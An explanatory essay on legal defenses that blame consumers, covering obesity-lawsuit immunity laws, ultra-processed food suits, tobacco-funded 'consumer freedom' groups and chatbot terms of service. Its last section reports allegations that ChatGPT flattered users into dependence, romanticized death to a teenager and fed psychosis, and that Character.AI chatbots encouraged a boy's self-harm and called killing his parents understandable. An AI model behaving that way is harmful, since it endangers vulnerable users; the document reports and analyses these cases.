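Sweet saw two possible ways around the common-knowledge defense. The first was that processing might have made familiar-looking food more dangerous than people expected, in which case they had not freely chosen the extra danger. He called the Chicken McNugget "a McFrankenstein creation" with many ingredients that no home cook uses. It had twice as much fat per ounce as a hamburger, and a customer who ordered it as the healthier option might not know any of this. The second was addiction, which he did not consider a commonly known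 danger of fast food. But the complaint did not explain how anyone could tell that the plaintiffs were addicted, or what in the food had addicted them.

The plaintiffs also had trouble linking their illnesses to McDonald's food. They had not said how often they ate there, and Sweet wanted facts suggesting that the food was a substantial cause despite heredity and everything else that affects weight. According to LSU Law's *Amended Complaint in the McFat Lawsuit*, he suggested that individual suits might do better on this point than a class action.

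The new complaint dropped the addiction claim and accused McDonald's of deception. The plaintiffs now said they had eaten at McDonald's three to five times a week, and that its advertising had led them to believe the food was healthy enough to eat daily. In September 2003 the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York dismissed this complaint too, and did not give the plaintiffs another chance to amend it.

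An appeals court revived part of the case in January 2005. Sweet had faulted the plaintiffs for not saying what else they ate, how much they exercised and whether the illnesses ran in their families. Rakoff (2005), in *Pelman v. McDonald's Corporation*, held that these were questions for discovery, when the two sides exchange evidence. New York's consumer protection statute also did not require the plaintiffs to prove they had relied on a particular advertisement.

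In 2010 a judge refused to let the case go ahead as a class action, which ended it, according to Brown. After eight years, no court had decided whether McDonald's deceived anyone. The courts also hadn't decided whether the two plaintiffs could have accepted the risk as children, because Sweet's test was based on what an ordinary consumer knows.

### How the industry won its laws

The restaurant industry sought legal protection before the McDonald's case was decided. Cara Wilking and Richard Daynard, two lawyers who study public health litigation, wrote in *Beyond Cheeseburgers* (2013) that the National Restaurant Association led federal and state campaigns for laws shielding the industry from tobacco-style lawsuits. Public opinion helped these campaigns. Newspapers treated the McDonald's case as a joke, and the founder of the Center for Consumer Freedom, a group with funding from restaurants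 and food companies, ridiculed the idea that customers did not know fast food was fattening.

The U.S. House of Representatives passed a federal version in 2004 and again in 2005, but neither bill got through the Senate. By Brown's count, 26 state legislatures passed such laws between 2003 and 2013. Minnesota's legislature also passed one, but Governor Mark Dayton vetoed it in 2011. Oklahoma's supreme court struck down that state's act in 2013 on grounds unrelated to food, and the legislature passed it again in 2025.

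### What the acts bar

The Texas act, an example of the stronger kind, protects food manufacturers and sellers, trade associations, and livestock and agricultural producers from liability "under any law of this state" for claims arising out of weight gain or obesity. It therefore bars claims under consumer protection law as well as claims of negligence and product liability.

Acts of this kind usually make an exception for companies that knowingly and willfully break state or federal rules. Under Idaho's act, the company must have intended to deceive or injure consumers, or actually known that its conduct was injurious, so even serious carelessness does not qualify.

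Even a plaintiff who fits the exception may face strict rules on what the complaint must contain. In ten states with broad acts, the complaint must describe the specific violation, and discovery then stops while the court considers the company's motion to dismiss. The plaintiff therefore has to explain what the company knew without having seen any of its files.

Wilking and Daynard reviewed 25 of the laws and divided them into broad and narrow types. Brown applies the same division to all 26:

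| | Broad acts | Narrow acts |
|---|---|---|
| Number of states | 17 | 9 |
| Negligence and product liability claims over obesity | Barred, with limited exceptions | Barred |
| Consumer protection claims | Usually allowed only for knowing and willful violations | Generally allowed |
| States with strict pleading rules and a halt to discovery | 10 | 2 |

When the appeals court revived Pelman's claim against McDonald's, it let her look for evidence. New York's consumer protection statute did not require her to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. Under a broad act with strict pleading rules, she would have had to allege intent or knowledge in detail and would probably never have seen the company's documents. A narrow act might not have barred her claim, although Brown warns that a court could still treat it as a personal injury claim and reject it.

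The acts may also affect state attorneys general, who sue under the same consumer protection statutes. Wilking and Daynard concluded that the narrow acts should not interfere with such suits. The broad acts are more likely to interfere, because a company sued by an attorney general over the cost of treating diabetes could argue that the claim arises out of obesity. Blocking such suits could be a serious loss for the public, since suits by states forced the cigarette companies to settle.

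The acts protect restaurants whether or not a customer consented to the risk, as did the immunity that California once gave tobacco companies. A restaurant has the same protection against a claim by a six-year-old as against one by a nutritionist.

### For and against closing the courts

Supporters of the acts are right that the danger is obvious. As McDonald's argued in the Pelman case, people commonly understand that eating hamburgers and fries for years can make them gain weight and harm their health. But a court can already dismiss a claim about an obvious danger, as Sweet did, so the acts make a difference mainly when the danger is not obvious, for example because of something in the processing that customers could not know about.

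Supporters of the laws that bar these suits have a better argument about cause. People's weight depends on their genes, exercise and everything else they eat, and a restaurant might settle a weak claim to avoid the expense of disproving it. In the early 2000s, almost one in four American adults visited a fast-food restaurant on any given day, so the number of possible plaintiffs was enormous. McDonald's warned that pizza parlors and neighborhood diners would be sued next. Judge Sweet took the risk of numerous lawsuits seriously, but he noted that most of those businesses do not process their food as heavily as McDonald's does.

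They also argue that legislatures, rather than juries, should decide what to do about obesity. This argument is partly sound. A jury hears about one plaintiff and cannot weigh the price of food against public health or write a rule for every restaurant. Congress can, and in 2010 it required large restaurant chains to post calorie counts. But the acts set no rules for food. Colorado's legislature declared obesity and related illnesses to be "long-term manifestations of poor choices". A legislature has a much better claim to displace the courts if it has studied a danger and chosen a remedy than if it has only blamed the customers.

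Critics object that the states barred obesity suits before the evidence was available. Smokers lost in court for decades before lawsuits brought out documents showing what cigarette companies knew. If legislatures had barred smokers' suits in the 1960s, many of those documents might still be secret. However, food companies' files may not contain anything similar, and the hope of finding something does not justify letting every suit proceed. A legislature could have addressed both concerns by allowing limited discovery to plaintiffs with specific evidence of concealment. Most of the broad acts instead require proof of what a company knew while delaying the discovery that could provide it.

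### Is food addictive?

Brown, a law student when the article appeared, wants states to amend the acts so that people can sue over food addiction. Brown treats the science as clear, arguing that many processed foods combine fat, sugar, salt and carbohydrates at levels not found in nature, and that these combinations can set off the same cycle of reward, withdrawal and craving as drugs.

There is good evidence that processed food makes people eat more. In a 2019 trial at the U.S. National Institutes of Health, Kevin Hall and colleagues gave 20 adults an ultra-processed diet for two weeks and a minimally processed one for another two. The participants could eat as much as they liked, and ate about 500 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet. But people can overeat without being addicted.

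The evidence for addiction is more disputed. Brown cites an experiment in which most rats chose sweetened water over cocaine. This shows that rats find sweetness very rewarding, but it hardly shows that soft drinks are more addictive than cocaine, because people do not behave that way. Brain studies have found similar responses to food and to drugs, but this is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the reward system responds to food in everyone.

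Researchers also disagree about what people become addicted to. Cigarettes contain nicotine, but nobody has identified a single equivalent in food. Some scientists therefore prefer the term "eating addiction", meaning a compulsive behavior like problem gambling rather than dependence on a substance. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual does not recognize food addiction as a disorder. The psychologist Adrian Meule, in a review that Brown cites, called it "highly controversial and heavily debated".

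The dispute matters in court because a company that designed an addictive food may have engineered the compulsion, whereas a particular product is harder to blame if the problem lies in a person's eating behavior. But companies can design for behavioral addictions too, as they do with slot machines.

Even if food addiction is real, it does not explain most obesity. In one study that Brown cites, 24.9 percent of overweight and obese people met the researchers' criteria for food addiction, compared with 11.1 percent of people of normal weight. An addiction claim could therefore help some plaintiffs show that they did not choose freely, but it would not support a general claim that obese customers cannot control what they eat.

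Brown also cites growing public belief in food addiction as a reason to amend the acts. But that belief could help the companies in court. Sweet thought an addiction claim might succeed because the danger was not common knowledge. Once most people believe that chips and cookies are addictive, a company can argue that it no longer needs to warn them.

### *Martinez v. Kraft Heinz*

Recent plaintiffs have sued over ultra-processed food instead of fast food. Ultra-processed food includes sodas, chips, many breakfast cereals and other products with ingredients not found in an ordinary kitchen. Bryce Martinez of Philadelphia learned at 16 that he had type 2 diabetes and non-alcoholic fatty liver disease. He sued eleven companies, including Kraft Heinz, Coca-Cola and Nestle USA. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that he accused them of using the tobacco industry's techniques to engineer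 and market addictive food without warning of the dangers.

Pennsylvania has no consumption act, so the case could test what happens when a legislature leaves the question to the courts. Judge Mia Perez dismissed it on August 25, 2025, because Martinez had not connected specific products to his illnesses (Insurance Journal, 2025). The law firm Haynes Boone reported that she found the complaint "woefully deficient". However, Drugwatch, a website about product lawsuits, quotes her as "deeply concerned" about how companies create and market such food.

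Martinez then proposed a 437-page complaint naming 179 products that he said he had eaten between 2009 and 2021. Perez rejected it on June 30, 2026. Agneshwar and Wiesner explain in *UPF Litigation Update* (2026) that she applied the "but-for" test, under which a plaintiff must show that he would have escaped the illness if a given product or company had not been involved. Martinez could not show that for any of the 179 products.

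The test is hard to meet for anyone who eats a varied diet of unhealthy food. Suppose a person would have developed diabetes from any 150 of the 179 products. He would still have become ill without any one of them, so none counts as a cause, even though together they made him ill. But it would also be unfair to make a cereal company pay for an illness that its cereal may not have affected.

Martinez tried to avoid this problem by invoking market-share liability, under which each company pays in proportion to its sales when nobody can tell whose product caused the harm. Agneshwar and Wiesner, who represent companies in such cases, report that Perez refused because the rule applies to equally harmful products, and Martinez's own complaint listed different ingredients in different foods. They consider proof of individual cause "likely insurmountable" in such suits. That may be too confident.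 O'Brien (2026) reported in *Lawyers seek revival of failed UPF lawsuit against Big Food* that Martinez's lawyers appealed to the Third Circuit in July. Muthusami, a Florida plaintiff, has meanwhile narrowed his or her complaint to one disease and about 80 products. Florida has a narrow consumption act, so that case could also show whether such an act bars a claim over a disease associated with obesity.

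The companies have not needed the informed-choice defense to defeat Martinez. It would have been weak against him because the first products on his list date from when he was about three.

### San Francisco's suit

San Francisco has tried to avoid having to prove individual causation. On December 2, 2025, the city sued ten manufacturers under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The Petrie-Flom Center's *The Food Wars and the Courts Part II* (2026) explains that because the city is suing over harm to the public, it does not have to prove that a particular product made a particular person ill. The city wants the companies to stop deceptive marketing, limit advertising to children, pay for consumer education and help cover its health care costs.

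San Francisco City Attorney David Chiu rejected the informed-choice defense in advance, saying that the case "is not about consumers making better choices". His office argues that shoppers have only the illusion of choice, because about 70 percent of the American food supply is ultra-processed and a handful of companies make most of it (San Francisco City Attorney, 2025). This is overstated, since supermarkets also sell eggs, rice and vegetables, although a parent with little money or time may find it much harder to make dinner from them.

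The city's argument about knowledge is more promising. It says that in April 1999 a Kraft vice president, Michael Mudd, warned the heads of the largest food companies that their products were harming public health on a scale comparable to tobacco. If the executives knew of a danger in the processing itself, their customers probably did not, but a warning that overeating makes people fat would have contained nothing new to the public.

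As of mid-2026, federal law did not define ultra-processed food, though federal agencies were working on a definition. California adopted its own in October 2025, in a law on school meals, shortly before the city sued. Because the category is so new to the law, a company can hardly claim that customers have long understood its dangers. But the companies can fairly complain that the city is suing them largely over food they sold before California defined the category. Greenberg Traurig's *Ultra-Processed Food Manufacturers Face New Litigation Challenges in California and Beyond* reports that their trade group, the Consumer Brands Association, argues that a company that follows federal food safety and labeling rules should not be liable for a public nuisance.

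The city will also have to show that ultra-processed food can cause the diseases it is suing over, though it need not trace any one resident's illness to a product. So far the two sides have mainly fought over which court should hear the case. A federal judge sent it back to state court in April 2026, and the city later failed to recover the roughly $83,000 it had spent on that dispute, according to *Judge denies San Francisco's $83K request in UPF suit* (O'Brien, 2026).

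Some researchers want other governments to bring similar suits. On November 30, Gearhardt (2026), in *Like Meta, We Should Be Suing Ultra-Processed Food Companies*, called for the kind of lawsuits social media companies have faced. California has no consumption act, but in the 17 states with broad ones, an attorney general who brought such a suit might first have to persuade a court that the act does not apply.

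## Who paid for the campaigns for smokers' rights and consumer freedom?

Money from the cigarette industry helped start the Center for Consumer Freedom, whose founder ridiculed the suit against McDonald's. It was one of several groups that argued in customers' name but got most of their money from companies. Fallin, Grana and Glantz (2014), in *'To quarterback behind the scenes, third-party efforts'*, trace some of these groups through the cigarette companies' internal documents. They explain that the industry worked through outside allies because it had little credibility with the public.

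### From doubt to freedom of choice

Cigarette companies did not always talk about choice. Pamela Mejia and her colleagues at the Berkeley Media Studies Group, which works with public health advocates, found arguments from personal responsibility strikingly absent from news reports, legislative testimony and industry documents from the 1950s and 1960s. The companies mostly used the press then to raise doubts about whether smoking was harmful. In news coverage from 1966 to 1991, the industry's messages about personal responsibility first appeared in 1977 and became its main public argument in the 1980s.

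Mejia (2014), in *Food industry messaging pulled from Big Tobacco playbook*, links tobacco companies' wording to the threats they faced. They presented smoking as personal freedom when opposing regulation, and as an informed choice when smokers' lawsuits became the bigger worry in the 1980s. Her dates are a little imprecise, since she also places the freedom argument in the early 1970s. Her explanation is plausible, but news coverage cannot show why the companies changed their language. By the 1980s, they could also point to years of warning labels.

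In court, the companies had blamed smokers for much longer. In *Casting blame on the tobacco victim*, Daynard and Gottlieb call this a cornerstone of the industry's defense from the 1950s to the mid-1990s. In Florida trials between 2008 and 2016, defense lawyers still relied on free choice and common knowledge, and used smokers' friends and relatives to show that the smokers must have known the danger.

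Tobacco companies rarely used the phrase "personal responsibility", preferring "freedom of choice". *Tobacco industry use of personal responsibility rhetoric in public relations and litigation* (Friedman, Cheyne and colleagues, 2015) found that they used "freedom of choice" in court to mean that people who chose to smoke were solely to blame for their injuries, and in public relations to mean that adults had a right to smoke.

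Using one phrase for both ideas makes them easy to confuse. A juror could oppose every cigarette tax and smoking ban and still find that Liggett should have warned Rose Cipollone. But someone who confuses the two ideas may conclude that because adults should be free to smoke, a sick smoker has no complaint against the company. The phrase shifts the discussion from what the company did to whether the state may interfere with adults.

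A 1987 public relations plan connected with the Cipollone case aimed to strengthen public belief in personal responsibility and informed choice, according to SourceWatch's *Personal Responsibility*, an entry in a wiki on corporate influence. In 1990 Tim Hyde, who ran R.J. Reynolds's national field operations, proposed building coalitions around "freedom, choice and privacy". He wanted a movement that would change how people thought about the role of government and big business in their lives.

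Food companies later used similar arguments, but usually in a gentler form. *How personal responsibility arguments help industries avoid regulation* (Mejia, 2013) compared the tobacco coverage with news about food and drink companies from 2000 to 2011. Tobacco companies had openly blamed their customers, while food companies mostly described themselves as "part of the solution".

### The National Smokers Alliance

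By the late 1980s, local campaigns against smoking in public places were succeeding, and R.J. Reynolds and Philip Morris began organizing smokers to oppose them. If the industry funded such groups and brought them to Washington, Brennan Dawson of the Tobacco Institute asked in 1990, "wouldn't they then be viewed as an arm of the tobacco industry?"

Philip Morris launched the National Smokers Alliance in 1993. Fallin and colleagues found that the company conceived the group, planned it with the public relations firm Burson-Marsteller and provided almost all its money, while presenting it as independent. Burson-Marsteller had set up a grassroots lobbying unit in 1992, and that unit created the alliance, according to Tobacco Tactics, a website that monitors the tobacco industry. The alliance's president, Thomas Humber, had handled the Philip Morris account at Burson-Marsteller and had earlier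 worked for the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson.

Stauber (1994) described the campaign's recruiting in a critical article, *National Smokers Alliance*. The campaign paid hundreds of young people, mostly unemployed college students, to sign up members in bars and bowling alleys. The head of the membership drive said that 180 recruiters in Chicago had enlisted more than 40,000 people in two months. Anyone who called a free number received three months of newsletters and stickers that smokers could leave in restaurants to show how much they had spent there. In one mailing, the campaign urged hundreds of thousands of smokers to write to the federal workplace safety agency and oppose a ban on smoking at work.

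The alliance left its corporate funders' names off its materials. Journalists had noticed the connection by May 1994, but smokers who signed cards in bowling alleys probably did not know about it.

Philip Morris later withdrew its support, and in July 1999 Humber wrote to Lorillard, another cigarette maker, asking for money, according to SourceWatch's *W Thomas Humber*. The alliance announced its closure in January 2001. In its final statement, the National Smokers Alliance (2001) claimed more than 3 million members and named Philip Morris, Brown & Williamson and Lorillard among its funders. It denied that it was out of money or defeated, but said that continuing would require too much fundraising.

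That explanation is hard to reconcile with the membership figure. Joining cost $10 in 1994, so 3 million paying members would have brought in $30 million. Most of the 3 million had probably paid little or nothing.

### Forest

Forest (Freedom Organisation for the Right to Enjoy Smoking Tobacco), the best-known British smokers' group, is older and more open about its funding. Sir Christopher Foxley-Norris, a retired air chief marshal, founded it in 1979. It acknowledges on its website that tobacco companies support it. It campaigned against smoking bans in pubs and later against plain cigarette packaging.

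In November 2014 Forest started a campaign called Action on Consumer Choice and invited the alcohol and fast-food industries to join, as Torjesen (2014) reported in *Tobacco industry lobbyists adopt new aggressive tactics*. Forest's director, Simon Clark, argued that if nobody respected smokers' freedoms, health campaigners would next target drinkers and people who like fast food.

This was partly right as a forecast. In 2018 Britain began taxing sugary drinks and Scotland set a minimum price for alcohol. But a person can consistently support one of these measures and oppose another, because the products differ in how addictive they are and how much harm moderate use does.

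### From Guest Choice to Consumer Freedom

Rick Berman, a Washington lobbyist, founded the Guest Choice Network in 1995 to fight restrictions on smoking in restaurants. Philip Morris pledged $600,000, most of the initial funding, according to a Washington Post report quoted in U.S. Right to Know's *Center for Consumer Freedom*. Powerbase's *Center for Consumer Freedom* reports that the agricultural company Monsanto gave $200,000 in 2001, and that the donation became public only through a whistleblower. Berman renamed the group the Center for Consumer Freedom in January 2002.

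By then the Center for Consumer Freedom was defending much more than smoking. It ran full-page advertisements that month against the animal rights group PETA and against Greenpeace, according to Stauber's *"ConsumerFreedom" Attacks Greenpeace in Newsweek*. SourceWatch's *Center for Consumer Freedom* quotes its description of its opponents as a "Nanny Culture" of "food cops, health care enforcers, anti-meat activists" and bureaucrats. The complaint about nannies fits officials who want to ban something better than it fits an animal rights group trying to persuade people to stop eating meat, since customers remain free to ignore the group.

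The center says that restaurants, food companies and individuals support it, but it does not name its donors because, it says, many of them fear aggressive activists. In 2014 someone secretly recorded Berman advising energy executives to "win ugly or lose pretty". The New York Times reported that he also assured them that his nonprofit groups could keep their donors anonymous. DeSmog's *Richard Berman, Tobacco To Fossil Fuels* (2014) connects the talk with his earlier work for Philip Morris.

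More than 40 percent of the center's expenses went to Berman's own company, according to U.S. Right to Know, an advocacy group that often criticizes the food industry. The group also reports that Charity Navigator, which rates charities, warned donors about these payments.

### Did the campaigns work?

The best count concerns the National Smokers Alliance. Givel (2004), in *Health advocates competing and winning at all levels of government*, recorded how its political campaigns ended between 1994 and 1999:

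| Level | Won | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| National | 4 | 1 |
| State | 1 | 3 |
| Local | 19 | 12 |

The alliance won 24 of its 40 campaigns. Some of these wins might have happened without it, because cigarette companies and other businesses were often lobbying for the same result, and the alliance may have chosen campaigns it expected to win. Givel's later article, *Consent and counter-mobilization* (2007), concludes that the alliance's efforts were effective "only for some campaigns".

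Fallin and colleagues are harsher, calling the smokers' rights groups ineffectual, especially at stopping local smoke-free laws. By Givel's count, though, the alliance won most of its local campaigns. Both could be true if the alliance won individual fights while far more towns passed smoke-free laws without much opposition. Fallin and colleagues were also judging the R.J. Reynolds groups.

In 1994 Philip Morris backed a California ballot measure that would have replaced hundreds of local smoking restrictions with a weaker state law. The measure's sponsors called themselves Californians for Statewide Smoking Restrictions, and according to Stauber, the name misled people into signing the petition. Health groups publicized the company's role, and about 71 percent of voters rejected the measure.

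Forest also lost its biggest fights. In 2006 the House of Commons voted 384 to 184 to ban smoking in pubs and private clubs in England, and in 2015 it voted 367 to 113 for plain packaging. Forest's campaigns may still have had smaller effects, such as delays or exemptions.

The effect of the Center for Consumer Freedom is even harder to isolate, because the restaurant industry was also lobbying directly for the laws against obesity lawsuits.

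Nobody seems to have tested whether jurors who saw these campaigns became more likely to blame smokers. The timing gives little reason to think the effect was large. The cigarette companies had almost never lost in court before the National Smokers Alliance existed, and they lost to Grady Carter in 1996, while it was active. Daynard and Gottlieb thought that by 1999 jurors were readier to reject the companies' attempts to blame smokers. But damaging internal documents were also coming out in those years, and without the campaigns, jurors might have turned against the companies even faster.

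### What the money proves

Many people believe that adults should be free to smoke, and would believe it even if no company had ever paid anyone to say so. A payment from Philip Morris does not make an argument for liberty false, and whether the state may protect adults from their own choices should be decided on the merits.

Accepting industry money does not show that a group was insincere. Cigarette companies, mainly Philip Morris, gave at least $5.3 million between 1991 and 2002 to Citizens for a Sound Economy, a free-market group co-founded by the industrialist David Koch. Of that, $400,000 paid for a campaign against President Clinton's health care plan, which included a cigarette tax of 75 cents a pack. The group opposed taxes in general. A former organizer for R.J. Reynolds said that "a tax is a tax is a tax to these guys". The companies were probably paying the group to do more, rather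 than to change its opinions.

Industry money weakens a group's claim to speak for customers, because smokers and cigarette companies want different things. Both may dislike cigarette taxes, but about two-thirds of American smokers want to quit, and Stauber reported in 1994 that half of smokers favored stricter regulation. A group run by smokers might have fought the taxes and also demanded honest information about nicotine, but Philip Morris had no reason to fund that demand.

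One document, apparently a list of Burson-Marsteller's ideas for using the alliance, shows how far the interests could diverge. SourceWatch's *Additional Items for Discussion* describes two of the ideas. Members could help pay for Philip Morris's lawsuits, and advertisements could draw customers away from Taco Bell, which had voluntarily banned smoking. These were only suggestions, but the second conflicted with the alliance's claim to support business owners who wanted to make their own decisions.

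Secret funding also makes it harder for readers to decide whom to trust. Few can check for themselves whether a smoking ban will ruin local restaurants, but those who know that a cigarette company paid for an estimate of the damage can look for a second one. Forest discloses its tobacco funding to its readers, whereas the National Smokers Alliance did not disclose its own to the people it recruited.

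There is a serious case for letting donors stay anonymous. In 1958 the U.S. Supreme Court protected the membership list of the NAACP, the civil rights organization, because members had lost their jobs and been put in physical danger when their membership was exposed. That reasoning may cover an individual who gives $50 to an unpopular cause, but it is much less convincing for a multinational company trying to influence the laws on its own products.

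Similar groups are still active. The Consumer Choice Center has operated since 2017 with funding from multinational tobacco companies, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Consumer Choice Center*. The center set up the World Vapers Alliance, which lobbies against restrictions on newer nicotine products.

Critics of these groups also have funders. The American Legacy Foundation, created by the 1998 settlement between the states and the cigarette makers, paid for SourceWatch's tobacco pages from 2006 to 2009. SourceWatch discloses this at the top of the pages, but the funding is still a reason to check them against the archived documents they cite.

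## Do a chatbot's terms of service put the risk on its user?

People who open a chatbot account accept terms of service, a contract the company wrote, whereas smokers buy cigarettes without signing anything. OpenAI relied on its terms in one of the first lawsuits over a user's death.

### OpenAI's answer in *Raine*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and soon began telling it about his suicidal thoughts, TechSpot reported. He died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. The *First Amended Complaint* includes claims of design defect and failure to warn, under both strict liability and negligence.

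OpenAI answered on November 25, 2025. It denied that ChatGPT had caused his death and said he had told the chatbot that his suicidal thoughts began years before he used it. It added that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company also argued that his own misuse had caused or contributed to the harm. TechSpot and Particle.news' *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen's Suicide* describe the terms of use it cited:

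- Users under 18 need a parent's consent.
- Users may not ask for advice about suicide or self-harm.
- Users may not get around the safety measures.
- Users agree that they "will not rely on output as a sole source of truth".

The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the answer "disturbing" and said OpenAI was blaming Adam for "engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act". Futurism quotes his claim that the company had twice changed its rules for the model to require it to take part in discussions of self-harm. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, the parents also allege that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged more than 200 of Adam's mentions of suicide, and that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times.

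These figures do not contradict OpenAI's, because the 1,275 mentions presumably include the roughly one hundred referrals to help. A jury would need to know what ChatGPT told him the rest of the time. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says that the parents quoted the chats selectively and that the company gave the court the transcripts under seal. The family later chose to keep only part of the transcripts sealed.

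No court appears to have ruled on these defenses. Judge Ethan Schulman of the San Francisco Superior Court, where the Raines sued, is overseeing 33 coordinated suits against OpenAI, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The proceeding is titled *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), but OpenAI argues that strict product liability does not apply because ChatGPT is a service rather than a product.

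### Four defenses that are easy to confuse

A company can blame the user in four different ways, and it has to prove something different each time:

| Defense | What the company must show | Effect if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | The user did something with the product that the company could not reasonably foresee, and this caused the harm | Can defeat a product claim |
| Comparative fault | The user was careless, and the carelessness contributed to the harm | Reduces the award by the user's share |
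| Assumption of risk | The user actually knew of the danger and voluntarily faced it | Traditionally defeats the claim; in California it usually only reduces the award |
| Contractual waiver | The user made a binding agreement that covers this claim, and the law allows it | Defeats the claim or caps the award |

Misuse is a difficult defense for OpenAI because the harm was foreseeable. California's standard jury instructions require a product's maker to prove that the misuse was highly extraordinary. OpenAI had a rule against asking for advice on self-harm, and it trained ChatGPT to respond to people in distress, so it clearly expected some users to raise the subject. The company can fairly say it cannot prevent everything it foresees, especially if a user works to get around its safeguards. But that argument is about whether ChatGPT's design was reasonable, which a jury would have to decide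 by comparing it with safer designs.

Under comparative fault, a jury would have to judge Adam by the standard of a careful 16-year-old, and some courts would not let the jury consider his fault at all. In 1988 the Supreme Court of New Jersey refused to let a hospital blame a suicidal patient for the act that its staff had a duty to prevent. Nobody has yet established that a chatbot company owes its users a similar duty.

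To show assumption of risk, OpenAI would have to prove that Adam knew ChatGPT itself could make his condition worse. He could learn from the referrals to crisis services that he was in danger, but not that the chatbot might be adding to it. The referrals do help the company on other points, such as whether it tried to protect him.

The terms that OpenAI cited are not waivers either. Three of them are rules of conduct, and a person who breaks a rule has not agreed to give up a legal claim. The clause about relying on output is closer to a waiver, and it might help the company against someone who filed a tax return on ChatGPT's advice without checking it. But the clause concerns factual accuracy, which has little to do with a chatbot's effect on a teenager's state of mind.

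### What a click proves

Courts have long treated software as a service and mostly resolved disputes about it under the user agreement, according to McWaters and Stubblefield (2026). Lawyers distinguish several kinds of online agreement. In a "clickwrap" agreement, the user ticks a box or presses a button to accept the terms. In a "browsewrap" agreement, the company posts its terms on the site and treats any use of the site as acceptance. A "sign-in wrap" agreement falls between the two, as the company places a notice beside the sign-up button that pressing it means accepting the terms.

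The US District Court for the Central District of California (2026) applied California's test for sign-in wraps in a case against Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children. The test requires a company to give reasonably conspicuous notice of its terms and the user to do something that clearly signals agreement. The court held that it was enough for Roblox to place a line below its "Sign Up" button telling users that "you are agreeing to the Terms of Use including the arbitration clause", with links to the terms.

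Clicking to accept terms of service can create a contract without proof that the user read them. That rule is sensible for contracts, since otherwise people could escape any agreement by refusing to read it. But the click may be almost worthless as evidence that the user knew of a danger and accepted it.

### When courts refuse to enforce a waiver

Some exculpatory clauses are unenforceable even if the customer understood them. The leading American case is *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963). A university hospital in Los Angeles required Hugo Tunkl to sign a release from liability for its employees' negligence before it would admit him. A jury found that he knew, or should have known, what he was signing, but the Supreme Court of California refused to enforce the release because it affected the public interest.

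The court listed six characteristics of such agreements and said that a clause could be invalid if it had only some of them. A general-purpose chatbot has several:

| Characteristic in *Tunkl* | Does a chatbot have it? |
|---|---|
| The business is of a kind suitable for public regulation | Probably, since legislatures have begun to regulate it |
| The service is of great public importance, often a practical necessity | Disputed |
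| The seller offers the service to any member of the public | Yes |
| The seller has a decisive advantage in bargaining | Yes, since ordinary users cannot negotiate |
| The contract is standard, and customers cannot pay more for protection against negligence | Usually |
| The customer is under the seller's control and exposed to its carelessness | Partly, since the company controls the answers but the user can leave |

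The main dispute would be over how much people need the chatbot. California courts have enforced many releases for gyms and dangerous sports such as scuba diving because these activities aren't necessities. A company could make the same argument about a chatbot that plays fictional characters, but would have more trouble if it had advertised the chatbot as a tutor or a source of health advice.

California law also bars a company from using a waiver to avoid liability for fraud or willful injury. In 2007 the state's supreme court held that a release generally cannot cover gross negligence either. That case concerned a disabled girl who drowned at a city summer camp after her mother had signed a release.

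The rule for products is stricter. Under the American Law Institute's later text on product liability, a buyer's waiver does not defeat a valid claim for personal injury caused by a new product. A waiver in ChatGPT's terms would do little to defeat such a claim if ChatGPT is a product, but if it is a service, a court would have to weigh the characteristics listed in *Tunkl*.

Courts have not settled whether apps and online platforms are products. According to National Law Review, a state court ruled in 2023 that Facebook is more like a service, while a federal court that year examined each disputed feature of several platforms separately. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida treated Character.AI as a product in the case of Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son had died by suicide after becoming attached to a chatbot on the app. The ruling, quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status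 as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, covers claims about defects in the app but not about ideas or expressions within it.

### "I agree" and the five conditions

Even an enforceable waiver does not show that a user accepted the risk in any ordinary sense. A user may know that chatbots make mistakes without knowing that long conversations with one could deepen despair or delusion. Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son, Mathias, died by suicide in April 2026, is one of the parents suing OpenAI. "If my son knew that there was a risk, he wouldn't have touched it," he said. Neither Habib's statement nor a sign-up screen proves what Mathias would have done if he had known.

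The companies can more easily show that users chose freely. People need a chatbot less than Tunkl needed a hospital, and most can stop using one whenever they like. But the states and families suing OpenAI allege that it designed ChatGPT to flatter users and imitate emotion so that they would depend on it. If they can prove this about a particular user, that person's choice at sign-up is weak evidence that they were still choosing freely six months later.

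Someone who was thinking clearly when they accepted the terms may also later become unable to judge whether to continue. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents several plaintiffs, says that ChatGPT caused two of its clients, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, to develop psychosis over several months. Chatbot companies cannot diagnose users from a distance, but they have far more information about how a conversation is going than a cigarette maker has about a smoker.

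Scope may be the hardest condition to meet, because a general-purpose chatbot has so many uses. Mathias Habib first used ChatGPT for schoolwork, photo captions and questions about faith. According to his family's lawsuit, it then took on the role of a philosophy mentor and romanticized death. Agreeing to use a chatbot for homework does not mean accepting the risk that it will do this.

A user's chatbot use can also harm people who never agreed to the terms, such as a parent without an account or a stranger whom the user attacks. In a suit over a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

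### The $100 cap

A mother in Texas told a Senate subcommittee that Character.AI, an app for talking to AI characters, had tried to hold her son to its terms of service. The mother, A.F. (2025), said in *Testimony of A.F* that her son, who is autistic, downloaded the app in 2023, when Apple's store rated it for ages 12 and up. He developed panic attacks and paranoia and began to harm himself. She said that chatbots on the app encouraged the self-harm and told him that killing his parents would be an understandable response to limits on his screen time. When she testified, he was living in a residential treatment center.

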